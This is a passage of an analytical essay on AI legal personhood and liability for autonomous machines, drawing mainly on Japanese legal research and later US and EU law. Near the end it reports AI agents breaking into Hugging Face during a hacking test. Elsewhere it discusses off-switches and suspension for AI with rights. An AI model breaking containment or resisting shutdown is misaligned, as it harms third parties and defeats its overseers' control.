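According to Asada, the group concluded that "at the present stage" the drawbacks of legal personality for AI outweigh the benefits, and that there is little need to create it. Another passage in the final report is slightly milder, describing legal personality as not necessarily needed at present. The public's reluctance to hold robots responsible in the accident survey adds weak support for the group's conclusion.

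The three findings depend more on law than on engineering, although "at the present stage" suggests that better technology might change the answer. More capable robots would not make it safer to test human beings for personhood. Zucca's conditions would weaken the abuse argument even if robots did not change. Technology matters most to the argument from company law, which assumes that each machine has an owner. Software that copied itself onto rented computers and belonged to nobody would be a difficulty for that argument. Even then, declaring the software a person would not help its victims unless it had money that a court could seize.

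Asada records a suggestion from the discussions that it might be better to recognise AI as having moral or legal agency without making it a person. On this view, an AI can be more than a tool because it actively influences people, and liability rules may have to take this influence into account. A possible example is a driving system that lulls its driver into looking away before a crash. A court could recognise the system's part in the crash and blame the driver less, without pretending that the system could pay a fine. That seems useful, although a court could reach much the same result by examining how the maker designed the system. The suggestion contributed to Inatani's later project.

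### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Hiroshi Nakagawa, whose summary of Solum appears above, works at the Japanese research institute RIKEN. In 2020 Nakagawa became vice-chair of a robotics society committee on law and ethics, which Inatani chaired. Nakagawa's *AIの法的人格* takes a more favourable view of personhood than Inatani's group did. It distinguishes three ways of treating AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on somebody's behalf.

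In one model, the agent is a tool, and the user gives it detailed orders and is responsible for everything it does. In a second, the user also buys insurance against losses from what the agent does on its own. Nakagawa warns that under this model it may be hard to tell, after a loss, whether the user gave poor instructions or the software misunderstood them. In the third, "corporate AI", the agent has its own assets and at least partial legal personality. It pays for losses itself, so the user gets compensation faster and does not bear the cost. People would also place more trust in an agent with more assets and could let it do more.

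The advantages Nakagawa lists mainly benefit the user. Like the pedestrian, a stranger whom the agent injures can recover only what the agent has. Nakagawa also accepts that a corporate AI may need insurance, which brings back the disputes over what a policy covers.

Yoshinori Okamoto argues in *Legal Personality and AI Rights of AGI* (2025) that rights for AGI would be primarily for the AI's own benefit, but could also help people live alongside superintelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human being's. Okamoto treats these rights as a matter of technical design as well as law, and uses the term "Humanitarian AI Alignment" for alignment that respects the AI's rights. The findings about company law and abuse do not refute this argument, because a subsidiary can pay damages but cannot protect a machine from mistreatment. But Okamoto's primary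 reason depends on the machine having interests of its own, a possibility that Asada's group had set aside as too remote.

Two papers from autumn 2026 disagree about whether such rights would be dangerous. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose both human-style and company-style personhood for AI. They argue that human-like rights require the right kind of consciousness, that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious AI would not qualify, partly because today's systems work in swarms. The point about swarms is good, because it is unclear which of a thousand copies would hold the rights. But a consciousness requirement is the kind of test that worried the Japanese lawyers, and anyone who adopts it needs a separate explanation of why a person in a permanent coma keeps every right.

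Some safety researchers fear that giving AI systems rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that US law would allow a compulsory off-switch even for an AI with the rights of a natural person. They distinguish permanent deletion, which might violate the AI's rights, from suspension, which stores its state so that somebody can restart it later. If suspension works, this removes one objection to rights for AI. They take no position on whether anyone should build systems that would deserve such rights.

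Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Some of these laws are not mainly about AI. Utah's also bars personhood for bodies of water, land and plants, according to Fox News, and Liebman (2026) studies such "nonpersonhood statutes" in relation to ecology and animal rights as well as AI.

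The Regulatory Review criticises the laws as premature and too categorical. It overstates their effect in arguing that they close the question permanently, since a legislature can repeal a statute. But the laws are still much firmer than the Japanese conclusion, which applied only to the present stage and was based on a comparison of costs and benefits.

The newer bills address the concern about abuse more directly. In September 2026 a Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, proposed that nobody should be able to use AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The sponsor of a pending Ohio bill told News From The States that courts should blame the human who did wrong and not a machine that "somebody hid behind". The Ohio bill would stop AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, and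 would make their users liable (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). But a user may have been unable to foresee or prevent the harm, so a rule like Ohio's could still make the wrong person liable.

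## Liability without personhood, and Shimpo's robot law

Inatani's group rejected legal personhood for machines but still had to decide who should be held responsible when a machine injures somebody. Its lawyers met three to six times a year with AI researchers, who first explained how learning systems behave. The group concluded that existing law would either deter developers or give them too much freedom.

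### Why "negligence" and "defect" fit badly

Asada's final report calls existing law "hazard-based", meaning that it deals with particular dangers, such as a frayed cable, that somebody could have found and removed. Liability for negligence depends on whether someone should have foreseen the danger. Product liability depends on a defect, which Japan's Product Liability Act defines as a lack of the safety a product should ordinarily have. A system that has learned from data may contain no such danger. It fails in a small share of cases, and nobody can predict which ones.

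Suppose human drivers cause 10 serious accidents per million trips and automated vehicles cause 2 (both figures are invented). In a city with 50 million trips a year, switching to automated vehicles would cut serious accidents from 500 to 100 a year. The maker can be almost certain that about 100 will happen, but cannot predict any one of them.

Suppose one of the 100 accidents kills a cyclist. The maker's liability depends almost entirely on how the court describes the event. The maker could foresee that its vehicles would sometimes kill people, so if the court asks about that, the maker looks negligent for selling something that prevents 400 accidents a year. But it could not foresee this crash, with this cyclist in this light. If the court asks about this crash instead, the maker owes nothing for it, and probably nothing for the other 99.

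It is also hard to say whether the vehicle has a "defect". It hardly seems defective overall, since it is five times safer than a human driver, but it does seem defective in this case because an ordinary driver might easily have avoided the cyclist. Japanese law also excuses a maker who proves that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

The diagnosis is a little too pessimistic about civil courts, which could consider the accident rate instead of the individual crash. A maker who could cheaply have reached 1 accident per million but did not do so has been careless, even if nobody could foresee the cyclist. Carelessness would be hard to prove, since the maker holds the test results. Criminal law is harder to apply because it normally requires a particular engineer or manager who should have prevented a particular death. The group's discussions then turned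 to virtue ethics, which judges a person's character and tendencies as well as single acts. The law could judge a machine's known failure rate as something like a tendency.

### Inatani's alternative

The group proposed "risk-based" rules, starting with wider strict liability, under which the maker pays for harm whether or not anyone was careless. If each serious accident costs 100 million yen and there are two per million trips, the maker pays an average of 200 yen a trip. Halving the accident rate would save 100 yen a trip, so the maker has a reason to do it if the improvement costs less than that. Under a negligence rule that treats every crash as unforeseeable, the same improvement would save the maker nothing.

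Strict liability could also burden a safe machine more than a dangerous human. If human drivers escaped liability for nine accidents in ten, they would pay only 100 yen a trip while causing five times as much harm as the machine. This matters less for cars in Japan, where whoever operates a car must compensate injured people unless they prove that they took care, that somebody else was at fault and that the car had no defect. It could matter for a medical robot that competes with human surgeons.

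The group also wanted companies to have a duty to respond after an accident by explaining what happened and dealing with it, because paying the victim does not reveal what went wrong. The accident survey had already shown that the public preferred this to punishment. Asada considers this emphasis on response the most original part of the legal work.

A company may not want to explain an accident if the explanation could convict it. To address this, prosecutors can use a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends charges against a company that cooperates and reforms. After a fatal crash, for example, the manufacturer might hand over its driving logs, repair the software in every vehicle and let an outsider check the repair. If it hid the logs or left the fault in place, the prosecution would resume. Imprisoning one engineer would do less to prevent another death, and might lead other engineers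 to keep fewer records.

The obvious objection is that this lets companies off lightly. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to defer a US fraud charge connected with two 737 MAX crashes that had killed 346 people. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme, but the case ended in November 2025 without a conviction. Inatani's version pairs the agreements with strict sanctions on companies that don't cooperate, which is right in principle, but the Boeing case suggests that prosecutors may find it hard to impose them on a very large company.

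A related worry is that companies will take less care if they expect a deal. Inatani reasons that criminal penalties for unpredictable harm do not make people more careful, because people who cannot tell what would get them punished will avoid building or using the technology. Strict liability would also still apply whatever the prosecutors agreed, as long as the deal did not cancel the victims' claims.

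The proposals are also very different from current Japanese law. The Penal Code punishes individuals, and prosecutors can charge a company only where a particular statute allows it. Since 2018 a company has been able to bargain with prosecutors by giving evidence about somebody else's crime, but not by promising to reform itself. Asada concedes that the gap is large and the proposals are still abstract, and reports that the group worked out stopgap measures.

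### The "multi-species society"

Inatani's next project ran from January 2020 to September 2023 and dealt with accidents in which a person and a machine act together. Anthropologists use "multi-species" for research on how people and other living things shape a common world, and Inatani included autonomous machines as well. In the final report, Inatani applies the earlier criticism of the split between subject and object to these accidents. If a machine subtly influences its user, modern law can only require the user to resist an influence the user never notices, or require the designer to predict every such influence, and Inatani thinks neither can comply.

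The best evidence for this came from psychology. People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In experiments with Yoshiyuki Ueda and other cognitive psychologists, Inatani's group found the effect to be large and very robust. Better machines fail more rarely, so their human supervisors become worse at noticing the failures. Inatani's report for fiscal 2022 records that the whole team agreed a law would be unrealistic and even dangerous if it relied on people to manage the risks of highly autonomous machines directly.

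That goes somewhat further than the experiments show. A person who is bad at spotting a rare error on a screen may still be good at deciding whether to put the machine on the road, or when to withdraw it. But the finding is a strong reason not to blame a driver for missing a mistake that happens once in ten thousand hours, and so a reason to make the company pay.

The pandemic kept volunteers out of the driving simulators, so the team and its partners at Cardiff University used online surveys instead. British respondents traced a self-driving car's accident to a few fairly clear causes, while Japanese respondents included vaguer causes and assigned more blame overall. Inatani connects this with more analytic thinking in the West and more holistic thinking in the East, and fears that hindsight will lead the Japanese public to blame companies too heavily. Differences in news coverage or in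 the translation of the questions might also explain some of the gap. But if Inatani is right, the public may be less willing to accept deferred prosecution in Japan than in Britain, because people will want someone held responsible even for what the company could not have known.

The surveys also covered cases in which an AI breaks a detailed traffic rule and either prevents or causes a serious accident. Inatani thinks these cases raise the question of whether machines should have to obey the same rules as people.

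The researchers hoped to use game theory to predict the effects of different liability rules. They ran trial simulations with a variable for how far people tolerate a machine's unintended behaviour, but did not produce a precise quantitative model, so the case for the new rules still rests mainly on argument.

Even so, the ideas reached the government. Inatani sat on the study group behind the economy ministry's three *Governance Innovation* reports, which recommend "agile governance". Under this approach, governments and companies keep revising their rules and systems as they learn about the risks, instead of settling everything in advance. The third report cites a paper from Inatani's project on the liability law that agile governance would need. The Digital Agency made agile governance one of its principles, and G7 digital ministers endorsed the need for it.

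According to Inatani, discussions with the ministry and a public centre for digital architecture had produced agreement by the end of fiscal 2022 on two minimum requirements: strict civil liability with conditions for exemption, and a strict system of company sanctions that uses deferred prosecution. Inatani does not set out the conditions for exemption, which would determine how strict the liability is in practice. If a maker could avoid liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care, most of the old negligence test would return. An exemption for makers who share their accident data and keep repairing their software would fit the rest of the plan better.

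Inatani reports that European colleagues had reservations about whether the approach fits their legal theories, but found it fairly persuasive on problems that current liability law hardly covers.

### Shimpo's robot law

Fumio Shimpo, who led the parallel project at Keio University, looked beyond the question of who pays for accidents. Shimpo (2017), in *The General Overview of Robot Law*, surveyed constitutional, administrative, civil and criminal law, and judged that the existing system was unlikely to solve every serious problem autonomous robots would raise. Shimpo (2018), in *The Principal Japanese AI and Robot Law*, describes AI and robots as "nothing more than tools" at their current stage, operating only as people intend. If autonomous robots came into use everywhere, though, the law would need to be thoroughly re-examined. Shimpo's main fear is that the internet's security problems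 will become physical, since malware in a self-driving car can kill somebody.

"Robot law" is Shimpo's name for this field of study. In slides on consumer protection, *AI、ロボット、IoT及びビッグデータの活用における消費者保護をめぐる諸課題について* (2018), Shimpo says the aim is not to pass a statute with that title, and that it is a misunderstanding to see dividing up liability after accidents as the main legal issue. Shimpo also observes that Japanese developers were holding back even where no regulation existed, which suggests that uncertainty can discourage them as much as a strict rule.

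Shimpo first presented eight principles for robot law in October 2015. Shimpo (2017), in *Robot and Artificial Intelligence Popularization and Legal Issues*, lists them as follows:

1. Humans first
2. Obedience to orders
3. Confidentiality
4. Limits on use
5. Security safeguards
6. Openness and transparency
7. Individual participation
8. Responsibility

The first two principles resemble the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey. Shimpo considers Asimov's laws a philosophy and wants norms with legal force. The last five principles have almost the same names as those in the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, and Shimpo was vice-chair of an OECD working party on security and privacy. This focus on privacy suits a household robot with cameras and microphones. The list is less helpful after a crash, because it doesn't specify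 who bears the "responsibility", or which principle takes priority when openness about an accident would expose a family's private life.

Shimpo wanted lawmakers to design such principles before robots became common, and called this approach "Robot Law by Design". As governments and companies published more and more AI principles, Shimpo argued in *The Pathway from Non-Binding Principles to Universal Principles* (2020) for a basic law instead of further non-binding statements. Shimpo had already sketched such a law in slides (2019), modelling it on Japan's basic law for the internet. The sketch had headings for research, the safety of emerging technologies, their use in government, and international cooperation.

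The Keio project planned three phases: identifying problems, examining possible measures, and recommending legislation. JST's evaluators rated the project's results as sufficient and credited it with going beyond these phases to put new systems into effect. They also praised its regular meetings on AI and society and its efforts to win Japan more influence over international rules.

### Shimpo on electronic personhood

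Shimpo was at first more open to electronic personhood than Inatani's group. At a forum in November 2016, Shimpo suggested that the law might eventually recognise an "AI person" alongside companies. An AI person would have duties as well as rights, including the duties to work and pay tax that the Japanese constitution places on citizens. If a company replaced its staff with AI, the AI could pay the tax the staff used to pay. Taxing the company would also work, but the suggestion shows that Shimpo was considering more than liability for accidents.

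By the 2018 slides, the suggestion had become a set of questions. Shimpo notes that a robot is movable property under current law, so it can be the object of a contract but not a party to one. But autonomous robots may start to look like parties. Shimpo asks whether a contract with an immature AI should be open to challenge, like a contract with a child, and whether a contract should stand if the AI pretended to be a human adult, as it does when a child lies about being an adult. Shimpo also imagines a consumer law that would void some purchases unless the seller had first made sure the customer knew an AI was doing the selling. This would protect customers without giving the AI any legal status.

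Shimpo's more recent work has gone in another direction. The Japanese summary of Shimpo (2024), in *Research and Development of Communicative Intelligence Systems and Legal / Social Norms*, describes experiments with talking robots meant to get people to obey the law, and does not mention legal personality. Shimpo's earlier remarks are not enough to establish firm support for electronic personhood, and this omission does not show that Shimpo has since turned against it.

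Shimpo and Inatani agree that negligence is poorly suited to deciding who answers for a machine's acts, because it requires foreseeability. A defective robot can give rise to product liability, but Shimpo doubts that makers can prevent every defect in advance, and leaves open who should bear strict liability and what happens when the AI is only a program. Inatani would make the company responsible and require it to pay, explain and repair. Shimpo's questions cover far more of the law, but Inatani's proposal would help the cyclist's family much more. Shimpo also became a secretary of the robotics society committee that Inatani chaired.

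### The law in late 2026

Japan now has an AI statute, but it does not settle these questions. According to Fukuoka (2025), in *Robotics / Artificial Intelligence Newsletter*, the government submitted the bill on 28 February 2025 with only four chapters and 28 articles. Parliament passed it that May. Articles 6 and 7 give responsibilities to research bodies and to businesses that use AI, according to Monolith Law Office. The act sets out how the government will promote AI, but contains no penalties for companies or rules on compensation. In form it is rather like the basic law Shimpo had sketched.

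Accidents therefore still fall under the Civil Code, the Product Liability Act and the Penal Code, the three laws that Legal 500's *Japan Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists for defective AI. The Product Liability Act covers movable goods, so it applies more easily to a robot with defective software than to the software alone. The government's main guidance for companies is the non-binding AI Guidelines for Business. Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026) reports that two ministries published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. A court might use the guidelines to judge what a careful company would have done, which would clarify the negligence test but not replace it.

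The European Union has changed its law more. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. These rules deal with much of the problem of proof. But liability still requires a defect, so a court would have to decide whether a vehicle with 2 accidents per million trips is as safe as people are entitled to expect. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on negligence claims involving AI.

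A lawsuit in California may show how well existing liability concepts apply to autonomous systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). If the court accepts that a break-in of this general kind was foreseeable, the state does not need to show that OpenAI could have predicted each agent's moves. Foreseeability would then be more useful in cases about autonomous systems than Inatani's group feared. But a company that tests hacking agents knows what they might do if they get out, and weak containment is fairly similar to a defect like a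 frayed cable. The law would still have more difficulty with the case of the cyclist hit by a vehicle whose maker had tested it well and could not have identified the fault.
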